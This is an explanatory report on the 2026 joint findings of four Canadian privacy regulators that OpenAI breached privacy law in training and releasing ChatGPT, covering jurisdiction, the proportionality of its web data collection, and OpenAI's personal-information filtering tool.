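# The Canadian privacy regulators' 2026 findings on OpenAI and ChatGPT

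## ChatGPT, the four regulators and how the investigation was done

On 6 May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators published a joint report on ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. The regulators were the federal Privacy Commissioner, Quebec's Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), and the Information and Privacy Commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta. They found that OpenAI had broken Canadian privacy law when it trained and released the versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also found that OpenAI had collected too much personal information (information about an identifiable individual) from the web, without valid consent (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, 2026). In his *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (2026), the federal Commissioner, Philippe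 Dufresne, said that the company had launched ChatGPT without fully dealing with known privacy problems. He accepted OpenAI's later changes and promises as a remedy. Quebec accepted them only in part, and British Columbia and Alberta did not accept them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or an instruction (a prompt), and the service replies with text, such as an answer, an article, a poem or computer code. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a machine-learning system that can produce plausible but not necessarily true text on almost any topic. It launched with GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI offers ChatGPT free or by subscription and sells other businesses access to its models for use in their own products. By OpenAI's count, in January 2024 ChatGPT had several million monthly users and several hundred thousand paying subscribers in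 Canada. The regulators investigated OpenAI OpCo, LLC, the San Francisco subsidiary that provides these products to the public.

### One company, four laws

Canada regulates how businesses handle personal information through both federal and provincial laws. The federal statute is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). British Columbia and Alberta each have a Personal Information Protection Act (the BC Act and the Alberta Act), and Quebec has its Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector (the Quebec Act). The federal government has declared all three provincial statutes "substantially similar" to PIPEDA, so they replace it for what a business does inside the province, unless the business falls in a class under federal authority. A company that serves the whole country through one website and sends data back and forth across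 the border to do so can face all four laws at once. OpenAI disputed parts of this.

Each regulator applied only its own statute, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* attributes their different results to differences between the laws. The joint report combines several decisions and has separate numbers in the federal series of findings (PIPEDA Findings #2026-002), in Alberta's, and in British Columbia's (2026 BCIPC 41). PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026) gives the British Columbia number and the report's length, 128 pages.

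Under all four laws a business must have a proper purpose for handling personal information. PIPEDA, the BC Act and the Alberta Act share a test: would a reasonable person consider the purpose appropriate in the circumstances? In applying it the federal regulator weighs five factors that come from the courts:

- how sensitive the information is;
- whether the business has a legitimate need;
- whether the practice actually meets that need;
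- whether some less intrusive method would do as well at a comparable cost;
- whether the loss of privacy is in proportion to the benefit.

The Quebec Act does not use a reasonable person test. It requires a business to have a serious and legitimate reason for collecting personal information, and to settle its purposes before collecting any. The business must also be able to prove that those purposes are legitimate, important and real, and that the intrusion on privacy is proportionate to them.

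The statutes differ most on consent. A person gives express consent by a clear statement or act. Implied consent is inferred by a business from the circumstances, and PIPEDA allows it in some cases. Under guidelines that the federal, BC and Alberta regulators issued together, a business must generally get express consent if the information is sensitive, if the person would not reasonably expect the practice, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. The BC and Alberta Acts do not contain the words "implied consent". They define a few situations in which the law treats a person as having agreed, such as when someone voluntarily hands over information for an obvious purpose, or has received a proper notice and has not objected. Outside these situations, a business needs express consent unless an exemption applies.

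Quebec's law starts with a duty to inform. A business that collects information directly from someone must explain, in simple and clear language, what the information is for. A person who then provides it consents to those uses. If the business gets the information from a third party, it generally needs the consent of the person the information is about. A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14.

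The duty of accuracy also varies. Under PIPEDA, information must be as accurate, complete and up to date as its intended use requires, and the Alberta Act is similar. In British Columbia, the duty arises only if the business is likely to use the information for a decision that affects the person, or to disclose it to another organisation. In Quebec, it arises only when the business actually uses the information for such a decision. These differences matter a good deal for a chatbot, which constantly produces statements about people but usually makes no decisions about them.

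The remaining duties differ less from one law to another. A business must be open about what it does with personal information, although the BC Act emphasizes the purposes of collection and the Quebec Act emphasizes notices and published policies. It must let people see the information it holds about them, tell them who has received it, and correct any errors. It may not keep information longer than it needs to, and it must put somebody in charge of compliance.

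One word recurs throughout the case. The regulators generally treat as sensitive, and so in need of stronger protection, information about:

- health and finances;
- ethnic or racial origin;
- political opinions, and religious or philosophical beliefs;
- genetic and biometric data;
- sex life or sexual orientation;
- young people.

Even a news article can contain sensitive personal information. The regulators give the example of an article about someone's past or suspected offence, which may also reveal the person's ethnic origin or health.

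They divided the case into seven issues:

| Issue | What the regulators asked about OpenAI | Paragraphs of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appropriate purpose | Did it collect, use and disclose personal information for a proper purpose, and only as much as it needed? | 57–116 |
| 2. Consent | Did it have valid consent, and did it tell people what they had a right to know? | 117–397 |
| 3. Openness | Was it open enough about its models and their training data? | 398–414 |
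| 4. Accuracy | Did it take reasonable steps to make ChatGPT's output about people accurate enough for its uses? | 415–455 |
| 5. Individual rights | Could people see, correct and delete their information? | 456–510 |
| 6. Retention | Did it have proper rules for keeping and destroying data? | 511–536 |
| 7. Accountability | Did it take responsibility for the information under its control? | 537–546 |

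Consent alone takes up half of the numbered paragraphs.

### From one complaint to a joint report

The case began when one person complained to the federal regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. The regulator announced its investigation on 4 April 2023 in a short notice, *OPC launches investigation into ChatGPT* (2023).

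Seven weeks later, on 25 May 2023, the federal regulator and the three provincial offices announced a joint investigation. The federal regulator had closed the original complaint, and each of the four offices had opened an investigation on its own initiative. They agreed to combine the investigations, partly to pool their expertise and partly to spare OpenAI from answering the same questions four times. The notice, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *OPC to investigate ChatGPT jointly with provincial privacy authorities* (2023), lists questions about consent, openness, access, accuracy, accountability and appropriate purpose. The list does not include retention, or how long OpenAI keeps its data, which had become a separate issue by the final report.

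The evidence came mainly from OpenAI. Its lawyers sent long written submissions, which included results from the company's internal evaluations. Investigators interviewed several employees, some at the San Francisco headquarters, some online and some at the federal regulator's offices in Gatineau, Quebec. Between November 2023 and May 2024, the team also tested ChatGPT as ordinary users in the federal regulator's technical laboratory. They opened accounts and recorded what the service told users about errors, and how often. They also tried the tool that lets users download their own data, and tested how OpenAI distinguishes public figures from private individuals. The regulators used press articles and outside studies for illustration and context, and state that they did not base any finding on them.

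During the investigation, OpenAI retired the two models being examined, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

After gathering evidence, the regulators sent OpenAI a confidential preliminary report with draft findings and recommendations, and met the company several times to discuss it. OpenAI replied on 2 September 2025. It maintained that it complied with the four laws in most respects, and it challenged the regulators' authority over part of the case. It also described safeguards that the regulators had not known about. The main one was a filtering tool that detects and masks private individuals' identifying details in training data. OpenAI had applied these measures only to later models, not to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

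In a letter of 2 March 2026, OpenAI argued for a narrow reading of Quebec's rule on default privacy settings. On 24 March it told the CAI that people who use ChatGPT without an account would see a notice about model training before their first message. Until then, they had seen it only after the first reply. The regulators published their findings six weeks later, a little over three years after the investigation was first announced.

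### How OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The legal arguments are hard to follow without some idea of what happens to a sentence from the web once OpenAI has it.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each token a numerical code. The model is a vast collection of other numbers, called weights, which represent the statistical relations between tokens in different contexts. Training a model means setting these weights.

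OpenAI did this in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token. Engineers call this "self-supervised" learning because the right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Suppose the text is a forum post that begins "my neighbour Anna has just". The model predicts the next word, and the training process then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the word the poster actually wrote more likely. Each adjustment has almost no effect, but over trillions of words they give the model a general facility with language and an ability to produce statements about people whom many pages mention.

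A model at this point can continue a text, but it is not yet much use for answering questions. The second stage, fine-tuning, shapes its behaviour, and it has two main steps:

1. In supervised learning, human trainers write prompts together with ideal answers, and OpenAI trains the model on those examples.
2. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the trainers take several answers that the model has produced to the same prompt and rank them from most to least appropriate. Answers of the kind that the trainers prefer earn a higher "reward", and the weights change accordingly. For GPT-4 OpenAI supplemented the human rankings with a reward model based on written rules.

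Fine-tuning is also the stage at which OpenAI trains its models to refuse, for example when a user asks for somebody's home address.

When a person then uses ChatGPT, software splits the prompt into tokens and feeds them through the model. The model generates the first token of the reply, which is often but not always the most likely one. It generates each later token from the prompt and the tokens it has already produced, and the software then turns the reply's tokens back into words. The model does not look up a record about anyone in this process, though GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, could sometimes search the web as well. A fluent answer about a real person may therefore be false, and OpenAI cannot correct it by editing an entry in a file.

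### Where the text came from

OpenAI told the regulators that it draws on four sources, and that each may contain personal information.

More than 99% of the pre-training data came from publicly accessible websites, which anyone can read free of charge. This category is much broader than "publicly available" information under Canadian law, which a business may use without consent. Some of the text came from organisations that had already gathered it, such as Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive goes back to 2008 and holds more than 250 billion pages. OpenAI said that it uses only selected data from that archive. It also runs its own crawler, GPTBot, which copies the content of websites. Site owners can instruct GPTBot to stay away, but OpenAI launched it in August 2023, too late for them to keep out most of the web text collected for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models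 in this case.

Licensed material made up the rest of the pre-training data, less than 1% of the total. It came from media outlets, a large vendor of stock images and suppliers of specialised knowledge. The licences the regulators name, from the Associated Press in July 2023 to the Guardian in February 2025, all came after GPT-4's release.

OpenAI uses the other two sources for fine-tuning. The first is part of the material from users' ChatGPT conversations, including the files they upload and the ratings they give. Individual users can opt out, and OpenAI excludes the conversations of business and university customers by default. The second is the work of human trainers, some of them employees and others contractors. The regulators did not examine consent for personal information in the texts the trainers wrote. OpenAI says it does not use account details or technical logs, such as names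 and internet addresses, for training.

OpenAI described the personal information in its training data as incidental, because it wanted a large and varied body of text and such text includes information about people. It added that removing all of this information was neither feasible nor desirable, because a model has to learn how names, addresses and similar details fit into a sentence before it can respond properly to prompts that contain them. The regulators disagreed that the collection was incidental. In their view, OpenAI collected significant amounts of personal information for training, even though it was not looking exclusively for personal information. They also treated the purposes OpenAI had listed (providing the service, improving it and developing new ones) as a single purpose, the development and deployment of ChatGPT.

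All four laws also contain some form of research exemption. OpenAI did not claim that it gathered its web and licensed data solely for research. The regulators accepted that the exemption might apply to particular uses in the future, case by case, but did not examine it further.

### What the regulators could not check

The four regulators asked to examine OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Their investigators therefore never examined the training data and could not measure for themselves how well the safeguards worked.

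The refusal weakens some parts of the report more than others. OpenAI admitted the most basic point, that it handles personal information, and the regulators took the admission as proof. The company also confirmed that it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children. These admissions are good evidence, since OpenAI had no reason to invent them. The regulators concluded from them that the training data "necessarily" included sensitive information. They inferred what the websites contained from the kinds of website included, but it is hard to see how the inference could be wrong when the data ran to trillions of words and only a few categories of site were removed.

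OpenAI reported that in an internal test GPT-3.5 blocked private or sensitive information in 98% of cases and GPT-4 in 100%, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners note that it provided no corroboration for these figures. They also could not verify the small share of licensed data. OpenAI described a process for periodically reviewing how long it keeps training data, but supplied no internal policy or other document as evidence. The test results for the new filtering tool also come from OpenAI, and the federal Commissioner relied heavily on that tool in accepting a remedy. The evidence that OpenAI broke the law is therefore firmer than the evidence that it has since fixed the problem. In Quebec, the missing proof can also count directly against OpenAI, because a business there must show that its collection was necessary.

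The regulators examined only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and did not test any later model, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5. They also left out OpenAI's image and video generators and anything its customers build with its models. Copyright, over which newspapers, writers and artists have sued OpenAI, fell outside the privacy statutes.

The regulators' documents differ on how far the findings apply to newer models. In the full report, the regulators write that the findings "may still be relevant" to other products if OpenAI develops and deploys them in a similar way. In its shorter overview, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada omits this condition and writes that the findings "are still relevant". The conditional wording is safer because, according to OpenAI, the company used the filtering tool on the training text for its current models, but not for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

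## Whether Canadian privacy law applied to OpenAI

OpenAI argued that Canadian privacy law did not reach much of what the regulators wanted to examine. It raised three objections:

- **Timing.** It had no office or employees in Canada, and had not released ChatGPT there, before 30 November 2022. The four laws therefore could not cover anything it did before that date.
- **Overlap.** The federal and British Columbia regulators could not both have authority over the same matter.
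- **Private use.** The laws did not cover answers that people generate with ChatGPT for their own personal or domestic purposes.

The regulators rejected all three objections. The one about timing mattered most, because OpenAI must have gathered and used GPT-3.5's pre-training text before the launch. If that objection had succeeded, the regulators could still have examined how the service affected Canadians afterwards, but they would have lost much of their case about the original collection of web data.

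### The "real and substantial connection" test

PIPEDA applies to an organisation outside Canada if it has a "real and substantial connection" to the country. Canadian courts use this phrase for two separate questions: whether a court may hear a case against a foreign defendant, and whether a Canadian law governs what a foreign company does.

On the first question, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025) on Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo explains that the connection must be between the events behind the claim and the place where the court sits. A Canadian traveller's claim over an injury abroad failed that test in Ontario, even though a credit card service based there had arranged part of the trip.

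The privacy regulators faced the second question. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia set out the principles for provincial laws in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), a ruling on an American facial recognition company. A court looks at how the province, the subject of the law and the company relate to one another. It also considers whether applying the law would respect other governments and be fair to the company. The connection has to be real and substantial, but it need not be the strongest one available.

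For PIPEDA, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners relied on earlier Federal Court rulings and listed six factors:

1. OpenAI offers its services in Canada and has active users and paying subscribers there.
2. Its terms of service apply to those users and deal with consent, access and correction.
3. People in Canada can visit its website and use ChatGPT.
4. It operates only through a website or app. In A.T. v. Globe24h.com (2017), the Federal Court held that a website operator needs no physical presence in Canada, because telecommunications occur "both here and there".
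5. Its business requires personal information to travel between Canada and the United States.
6. It used personal information from users in Canada, or from Canadian sources, to develop and run ChatGPT.

Together, these factors make it easy to argue that Canadian privacy law applied after the launch. But the first three all depend on OpenAI having Canadian customers, and OpenAI argued that it had none when it did the early training.

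### Data gathered before the launch

For the earlier period, the regulators relied on the data used to develop ChatGPT, which OpenAI acknowledged included personal information about people in Canada or from Canadian sources, such as online platforms based there. They considered ChatGPT's development "inextricably connected" to the later business of offering the service. They also noted that OpenAI had kept the old datasets and was still using them to train models.

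OpenAI's continued use of the data is hard to dispute, and it brings the company's present storage and use of the data under Canadian law, regardless of when the company first obtained it. But the regulators also needed to show that the law applied when OpenAI copied the pages, and continued use does not establish that. For that, they needed the link between development and release, which they asserted in a few lines without citing a court ruling on the point.

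Three months earlier, a Court of Appeal for British Columbia ruling on Clearview had supported the regulators' position on jurisdiction. Clearview stopped marketing in the province in July 2020 but kept collecting images of people there. The court held that this collection was a sufficient connection to the province for its privacy law to apply, even though Clearview no longer did business there. Clearview's business depended on collecting images of faces from everywhere, and the company said it could not exclude British Columbia.

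Before its launch, OpenAI was in a similar position, with data from Canada but, by its own account, no business there. The comparison is inexact because Clearview had already sold or tested its product in British Columbia, and its database consisted of personal information, while much of the text used to train a language model is not about identifiable people. The court also distinguished systematic collection from an "incidental touching" of someone's data. Still, the scale of OpenAI's collection puts it closer to Clearview than to a foreign website that records one Canadian visitor.

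### Quebec's ground: where the person lives

Quebec's CAI endorsed the six factors and added a ground of its own. The Quebec Act covers people and companies that handle personal information while carrying on an enterprise. The CAI held that the Act can apply to a company with no office or employees in the province. It reasoned that an invasion of privacy occurs where the affected person lives, so the affected people's residence in Quebec was a sufficient link in this case.

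It cited Moran v. Pyle (1975) for this. In that case, the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a claim to proceed in Saskatchewan, where a man had died, against a company that had made the allegedly faulty product in Ontario. British Columbia's courts have reasoned similarly about privacy. According to the law firm Torys (2025), the province's Supreme Court held in the Clearview case that the privacy law of the place where a person lives protects their information, even when it is available online.

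Residence is a more direct answer to the timing objection than the list of six factors. If OpenAI collected a Montreal resident's blog post in 2021, that person already lived in Quebec, and ChatGPT's launch date makes no difference. But taken alone, the residence principle would subject a business anywhere in the world to Quebec law as soon as it handled information about one Quebecer. The CAI did not go that far. It also relied on the use of Quebecers' information to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that OpenAI continued to hold and use such information to support the two models.

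Alberta's regulator relied on its earlier investigation of LifeLabs, a medical laboratory company, in which it had concluded that an organisation that handles personal information in Alberta must follow Alberta's law in its practices throughout the organisation. It also cited a 2025 Alberta ruling against Clearview, which had chosen to do business in the province and had collected Albertans' information, some of it from websites with servers there. The point about choosing to do business in Alberta fits OpenAI better after ChatGPT's launch than before it.

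### Toronto Star v. OpenAI

The regulators said their approach was consistent with a 2025 ruling of the Ontario Superior Court, Toronto Star Newspapers Limited v. OpenAI Inc. The case began in 2024, when a group of Canadian news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the CBC, sued OpenAI companies for copying their articles to train models. They claimed copyright infringement, breach of their websites' terms of use, and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at their expense). OpenAI replied that the alleged acts took place outside Canada and that the case belonged in the United States.

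Justice Jessica Kimmel let the case proceed against six of the ten defendants. The six include OpenAI OpCo, the company that the privacy regulators investigated (Cottier and McCann, *Ontario Court Confirms Jurisdiction in OpenAI Copyright Dispute*).

At this stage the publishers needed only a "good arguable case" for at least one recognised link with Ontario, not proof of their claims. OpenAI could then try to show that the link was too weak. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) identifies three links that the judge accepted: some of the companies carried on business in Ontario, some of the alleged infringements took place there, and contracts connected with the dispute were made there. The evidence of business in Ontario consisted entirely of online activity. OpenAI had crawled Canadian websites, used the content to develop its models, and advertised and provided services to people in the province.

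Barry Sookman, who is also one of Facebook's lawyers in its privacy case at the Supreme Court, objected that the judge had overlooked later Supreme Court decisions. On his reading, a company carries on business in a province only if it is physically present there.

The Ontario Court of Appeal has since rejected that argument and dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to a Canadian Press story republished by HeadTopics as *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*. The law firm Bennett Jones explains in *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) that the Supreme Court had warned against relying on a mere virtual presence, but had never had to decide when online trade is enough. The Court of Appeal found that contracts, advertising and licences to customers in Ontario were enough to make an arguable case.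 Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) reports that the court also found that the United States was not clearly a better place for the trial.

Radio-Canada's *OpenAI en appel pour qu'une plainte de médias canadiens soit entendue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers admitted that people in Ontario could use ChatGPT and that some of the information came from servers in the province. They maintained that the alleged infringement nevertheless happened abroad.

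The appeal ruling makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on having no Canadian office. It is less helpful to the regulators for the period before the launch, because a company makes contracts, advertises and sells licences once it has something to offer. The two Ontario rulings also concern a court's power over a defendant. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia stressed that whether a province's law applies to a company depends on different considerations.

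The Ontario litigation has also not settled whether Canada's Copyright Act covers copying done abroad. Barry Sookman points to Federal Court rulings under which only the place of copying matters. OpenAI is making a similar argument in India. According to Business Today's *OpenAI says Indian copyright law cannot govern overseas AI training*, it is challenging a Delhi High Court finding that Indian law applied because OpenAI had accessed the material from India. Even if OpenAI won on this point, the result would not apply directly to privacy law. Copyright law gives owners control over copying, whereas privacy law regulates how an organisation collects and uses information about a person, who may be in Canada even if the server is not.

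### Answers for a user's private purposes

PIPEDA, the BC Act and the Alberta Act exempt personal information that an individual handles for purely personal or domestic purposes. Without this exemption, someone who kept a list of friends' birthdays could have the same privacy duties as a business. OpenAI argued that, by the same reasoning, these laws do not cover many of ChatGPT's answers.

The regulators replied that the exemption protects individuals, while OpenAI is an organisation engaged in commercial activity. If a user asks ChatGPT about a neighbour out of curiosity, the user may well be exempt. But OpenAI also handles the neighbour's information when ChatGPT produces the answer, and it does so as part of a business that sells subscriptions and access to its models. The exemption requires an exclusively personal or domestic purpose, which OpenAI does not have.

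This was OpenAI's weakest objection. If a customer's private motive could exempt the supplier, a company that sold background reports on people would escape the law whenever the buyer was merely curious. The objection also applied only to ChatGPT's answers, not to the collection of data to train the models.

### Two regulators in British Columbia

OpenAI based its overlap objection on section 3(2)(c) of the BC Act, under which the Act does not apply to the collection, use or disclosure of personal information "if the federal Act applies" to it. The federal regulator was applying PIPEDA, the federal Act, to ChatGPT, so OpenAI argued that British Columbia's regulator could not apply the BC Act.

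The regulators first responded by citing a 2004 federal order, the Organizations in the Province of British Columbia Exemption Order. Under this order, the BC Act replaces the main part of PIPEDA within the province, so section 3(2)(c) does not stop the BC Act from applying to what a business does there. For example, a Vancouver shop that keeps its customer list in the province answers to the provincial regulator. PIPEDA still covers information that crosses the province's borders in the course of business.

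When someone in Vancouver types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI collects information from a person in British Columbia and also sends it across the border. To explain why both laws could apply, the regulators relied on cooperative federalism, the principle that courts should favour readings that let federal and provincial laws operate side by side. Both levels of government can legislate on privacy, the provinces through their power over property and civil rights and Parliament through its power over trade and commerce. Under OpenAI's reading, the provincial regulator would lose authority whenever the federal one also had it, which the regulators considered contrary to how the two statutes were meant to work together.

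Earlier joint investigations of Facebook and TikTok had dealt with the same argument, and the regulators cite a 2023 Federal Court judgment in the Facebook case as confirming their position. That case, *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, has since been appealed to the Supreme Court of Canada, which heard it on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision, according to the court's docket.

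The 2026 Clearview ruling, the other main source the regulators cite, supports them less directly. They say it confirms British Columbia's authority in a joint investigation. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia did approve of overlapping regulation, quoting the Supreme Court's acceptance in a securities fraud case that such overlap is "a feature, not a flaw". But section 3(2)(c) was not among the issues the Court of Appeal listed for decision.

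The overlap objection looks like the strongest of the three because it rests on the words of the statute. Section 3(2)(c) refers to a particular collection, use or disclosure, which suggests that each act falls under one law or the other. The exemption order also divides activity by place. The order shows that British Columbia can have a role, but the regulators did not sort OpenAI's activities into those within the province and those that crossed its borders. Cooperative federalism can help a court choose between plausible readings of an unclear provision, but it is a weaker answer if the provision is clear. The regulators' best response is probably that an online exchange happens in two places, so each regulator can deal with its own part, though they did not develop this point when answering the objection.

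Winning this argument would have removed British Columbia's findings, but PIPEDA would still have applied to OpenAI. The company would still have benefited, because British Columbia's regulator can issue binding orders, while the federal regulator can only make recommendations.

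## Whether collecting so much web data was proportionate

After deciding that their laws applied, the regulators asked whether OpenAI had a proper purpose for handling personal information and whether it took more than it needed. They accepted that developing and running a chatbot was a proper purpose, and they accepted OpenAI's use of a sample of its users' conversations for that purpose. But they found that its collection from websites and licensed sources for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was "overbroad" and breached all four laws.

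### Why the purpose passed

The federal regulator's five factors are sensitivity, need, effectiveness, alternatives and proportionality. Courts require the regulator to apply them flexibly, from the viewpoint of a reasonable person. In the Facebook case, now before the Supreme Court, the Federal Court of Appeal held in 2024 that only the individual has a right at stake in this balance. The company's need for information is a weaker claim.

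Alberta's regulator asks whether there is a legitimate issue to address, whether collecting the information is likely to address it, and whether the organisation collects it reasonably. British Columbia's regulator considers similar points.

On need, OpenAI said it built ChatGPT to "provide benefits to humanity" by helping with everyday tasks, research and creative work. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted this, and cited translation, coding and health care as promising uses. They also listed dangers, including false statements about people, damage to reputations and help for cyberattackers. On effectiveness, their own tests and published research led them to accept that such models are good at producing, summarising and translating text. They considered the accuracy of that text separately.

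Quebec's CAI went further and accepted OpenAI's argument that a model must learn how personal information fits into a sentence. One reason was that a model must be able to recognize private details before it can refuse to disclose them. The CAI accepted the argument on the condition that OpenAI have adequate safeguards.

OpenAI objected that it knew of no case in which Canadian commissioners had approved a company's purpose but condemned its use of publicly accessible information. The regulators responded by citing the federal regulator's 2020 findings on RateMDs, a website where patients review doctors. The federal regulator had found it acceptable for the site to publish reviews but not to charge doctors to remove them. The case shows that regulators can accept a company's purpose and still reject one of its practices, but it is a weak precedent for OpenAI's case because it concerned a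 fee for removing reviews, not how much information a company may collect.

### What OpenAI removed and what it kept

The web collection failed on the last two factors, alternatives and proportionality, and the main reason was how little OpenAI had filtered out.

For GPT-3, the 2020 model from which GPT-3.5 was developed, OpenAI said it took steps to avoid pirated material and to remove duplicates, spam, hate speech, erotic content and child sexual abuse material. From GPT-4 onwards, it also removed some sites that exist to compile personal information, such as the people-search services CheckPeople and InfoTracer and the genealogy site FamilyTreeNow. It said it did not bypass paywalls or logins, or collect data from the dark web.

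Most of these exclusions kept out illegal, offensive or useless text and had little to do with privacy. Removing duplicates reduced personal information mainly as a side effect. The people-search exclusion was specifically meant to protect privacy, but OpenAI described it as an additional step for GPT-4, so it apparently wasn't used for GPT-3.5.

OpenAI did not screen out social media, children's websites, or websites likely to hold sensitive information about other vulnerable groups. The regulators inferred that the data also included discussion forums, because OpenAI had removed so few categories of website. People write on such sites about their illnesses, relatives and neighbours, and what they write is often wrong.

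The regulators identified several harms from collecting so much web data. A model might disclose private details in an answer, or someone might break into the stored training data. People lost control over what they had posted, or what others had posted about them. People who learned of the practice might also become less willing to speak openly online. The regulators did not estimate how often any of these harms had occurred. They treated them all as risks that grew with the amount of personal information collected. That is reasonable for disclosures and break-ins, but people lost control of their information as soon as OpenAI copied it.

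### OpenAI's defence of its method

OpenAI's first argument was that the personal information was "incidental", a claim the regulators had already rejected. Proportionality depends on what OpenAI collected as well as what it was looking for, so it still had to account for the personal information it did not seek.

OpenAI also argued that its processing was not intrusive because it did not index the training text by person or use it to build profiles, and because it converted the text into tokens before training. The regulators replied only that OpenAI had acknowledged privacy risks in the practice.

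The absence of an index matters, because an organisation that assembles a file on each person can do them more harm than one that stores unsorted pages. Tokenisation gives much less protection, because anyone with the code table can turn the tokens back into text, such as a home address. ChatGPT's own software does this every time it displays an answer.

The regulators next considered whether the collection was necessary. OpenAI said that a general-purpose model needs large and diverse data, including casual exchanges, to learn how people use language outside edited writing, without endorsing what they say as true. The regulators accepted that a large and varied body of text may help. But the argument supports collecting informal language more than it supports keeping personal details such as names, since a model can learn where a telephone number goes in a sentence without seeing anybody's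 real number.

OpenAI said that no less intrusive method could produce a highly capable model. It said that complete anonymisation was technically impossible without damaging the model, and that newer techniques such as synthetic data (artificially generated text) did not yet solve this problem. As evidence, it cited a September 2025 Google study of VaultGemma, a model Google trained with differential privacy.

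Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model, usually by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. If two datasets differ in a single example, the probability of any training outcome can differ between them by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a very small allowance, δ. When ε is small, someone who examines the model can learn almost nothing about whether that example was in the data.

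Google reported that its model was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-2, and took significantly more computing power to train. The regulators replied that Google had also called it a significant step forward and expected further research to narrow the gap. But if the method was still five years behind in 2025, it was no practical substitute when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. The study does not show whether a cruder measure, such as leaving out certain websites or masking names, would have worked.

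The regulators also cited the Facebook ruling, in which the Federal Court of Appeal held that a company cannot reduce its privacy duties by pointing to an impossibility that its own business model created.

### The filtering tool

The regulators' main evidence that OpenAI could have done better was the filtering tool OpenAI disclosed to them in September 2025. OpenAI uses the tool on web text and licensed data, and also on conversations, in place of a filter it had obtained from another company.

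According to OpenAI, the tool masks private individuals' names and social media handles, along with personal telephone numbers, email addresses and home addresses. It uses the surrounding text to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters. For a public figure, it should mask a home address or personal number but keep a business address that may interest the public. OpenAI also said the tool can detect kinds of private information it was never trained to recognise.

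The tool leaves opinions and personal characteristics in the text. If a forum post says that a named woman has depression, the tool should mask her name but leave the statement about depression. This protects her if her name was the only clue to her identity. It does less for someone described as "the pharmacist in our village", because her neighbours can still recognise her.

OpenAI gave the regulators results from two tests:

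- **A public benchmark.** PII-Masking-300k is a set of roughly 300,000 artificial text samples with the personal details labelled. After OpenAI fine-tuned the tool on a small part of it, the tool reached 98–99% recall, the share of true identifiers that it finds, with 3–6% false positives.
- **Artificial chats.** Professional annotators labelled 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts, and OpenAI reported substantial agreement between the tool and the annotators. The tool found 25% more identifiers than the old filter and produced over 96% fewer false positives.

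The second result also implies that the old filter found at most 80% of the identifiers (100 divided by 1.25), since the new tool cannot have found more than 100% of them.

Even at 98% recall, the tool could leave many private identifiers in a very large dataset. It would miss 20,000 out of a million, or 10,000 at 99% recall. OpenAI's training data runs to trillions of words. If one word in a thousand belonged to a separate private identifier, a trillion words would contain a billion identifiers, and the tool would miss 20 million of them at 98% recall. The one-in-a-thousand rate is only an illustration, since OpenAI has published no count.

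The tool is also more likely to miss a name at least once if the name appears on many pages. If a private person's name appears on 50 pages and the tool has an independent 2% chance of missing it on each, the chance that at least one mention remains is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. But a model is much less likely to learn a fact from one remaining mention than from 50, so masking can reduce what the model retains even when it fails to remove a name entirely.

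False positives also remove harmless data. If the 3–6% refers to the share of masked items that were harmless, masking 980,000 true identifiers would mean masking about 30,000 to 63,000 other items by mistake. That loss is probably tolerable when training a language model.

### What tests of the published version show

OpenAI has since published a tool that is very probably closely related to the one the regulators considered, which they never name. In a brochure dated the month before its reply to the regulators, OpenAI (2025) described a "Privacy Filter" that masks personal information in training data, and this description closely matches the regulators' account. In April 2026, shortly before the regulators reported, OpenAI released a model of the same name for anyone to download and said that it uses a fine-tuned version internally.

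The published model labels every token in a passage, using the words on both sides, and then chooses the most plausible start and end for each item. Its eight labels cover names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, private web addresses, private dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It has no labels for health, religion, politics or sexuality. Like the tool the regulators described, it protects sensitive information by removing the link to a person.

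OpenAI reports that this version masked 98.04% of the identifiers in the PII-Masking-300k benchmark. Of the items it masked, 94.04% were true identifiers, or 96.79% after OpenAI corrected errors in the benchmark's labels. The other 3–6% were false positives, which matches the false-positive figure that OpenAI gave the regulators and suggests that their figure is a percentage of masked items.

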